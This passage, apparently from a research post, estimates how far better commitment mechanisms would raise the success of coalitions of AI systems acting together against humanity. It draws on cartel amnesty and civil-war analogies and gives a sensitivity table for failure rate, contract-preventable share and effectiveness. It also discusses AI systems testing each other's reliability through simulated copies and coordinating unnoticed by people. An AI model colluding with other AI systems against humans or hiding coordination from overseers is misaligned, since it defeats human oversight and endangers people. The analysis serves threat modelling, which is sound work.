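*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, is more pessimistic, arguing that keeping one's word to someone who can no longer help or harm you is a peculiar human habit, which AI systems need not have. If so, buying a promise from a powerful AI system would be pointless, although buying evidence from a weak one could still work. The same argument applies to promises between AI systems, unless they have some way to bind themselves.

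Offers from humans would affect an AI coalition much as amnesty programmes affect cartels. The offers improve what each member would get by leaving, and if the coalition needs all ten of its members, humans have to persuade only one. But firms mostly confessed to cartels that were already unprofitable, so offers may have less effect on a coalition that expects to win.

### The estimate

The following figures apply to AI systems with different goals that could gain by acting together against humanity. They are judgements, not measurements.

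I have no data for the failure rate F. I put it at 0.7 because secrecy, disagreement and human countermeasures could each stop a coalition. A plausible range for s is 0.2 to 0.6. The low end is above most of the cartel range because betrayal could be fatal and fear of it keeps some coalitions from forming. The high end is near the top of the civil war range.

The effectiveness e could be almost anything. Today it would be low, because no one can reliably tell from a neural network's weights whether it will keep a promise. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility* suggested that two systems could run copies of each other in invented situations and see whether the copies betray them. This would work only if the copies could not tell they were being tested.

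| Input | Low | Middle | High | Coalitions saved per 100 attempts, at the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without the mechanism (F) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8 and 14 |
| Contract-preventable share (s) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 and 17 |
| Effectiveness of the mechanism (e) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 and 22 |

The last column shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the other two stay at their middle values. With all three in the middle, better commitment lowers the failure rate from 70% to 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 59%, preventing about 11 failures per 100 coalitions. It prevents 1 if all three inputs are low and 43 if all are high.

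The estimate depends most on e, the effectiveness of the mechanism, and human history provides the least evidence about it. The historical evidence mainly narrows the range of s, and most of the uncertainty would remain even if we knew s exactly. If AI systems learned to predict reliably whether a partner would betray them, and could do so without people noticing, e might rise from 0.4 to 0.8, which would double the number of coalitions saved from 11 to 22.
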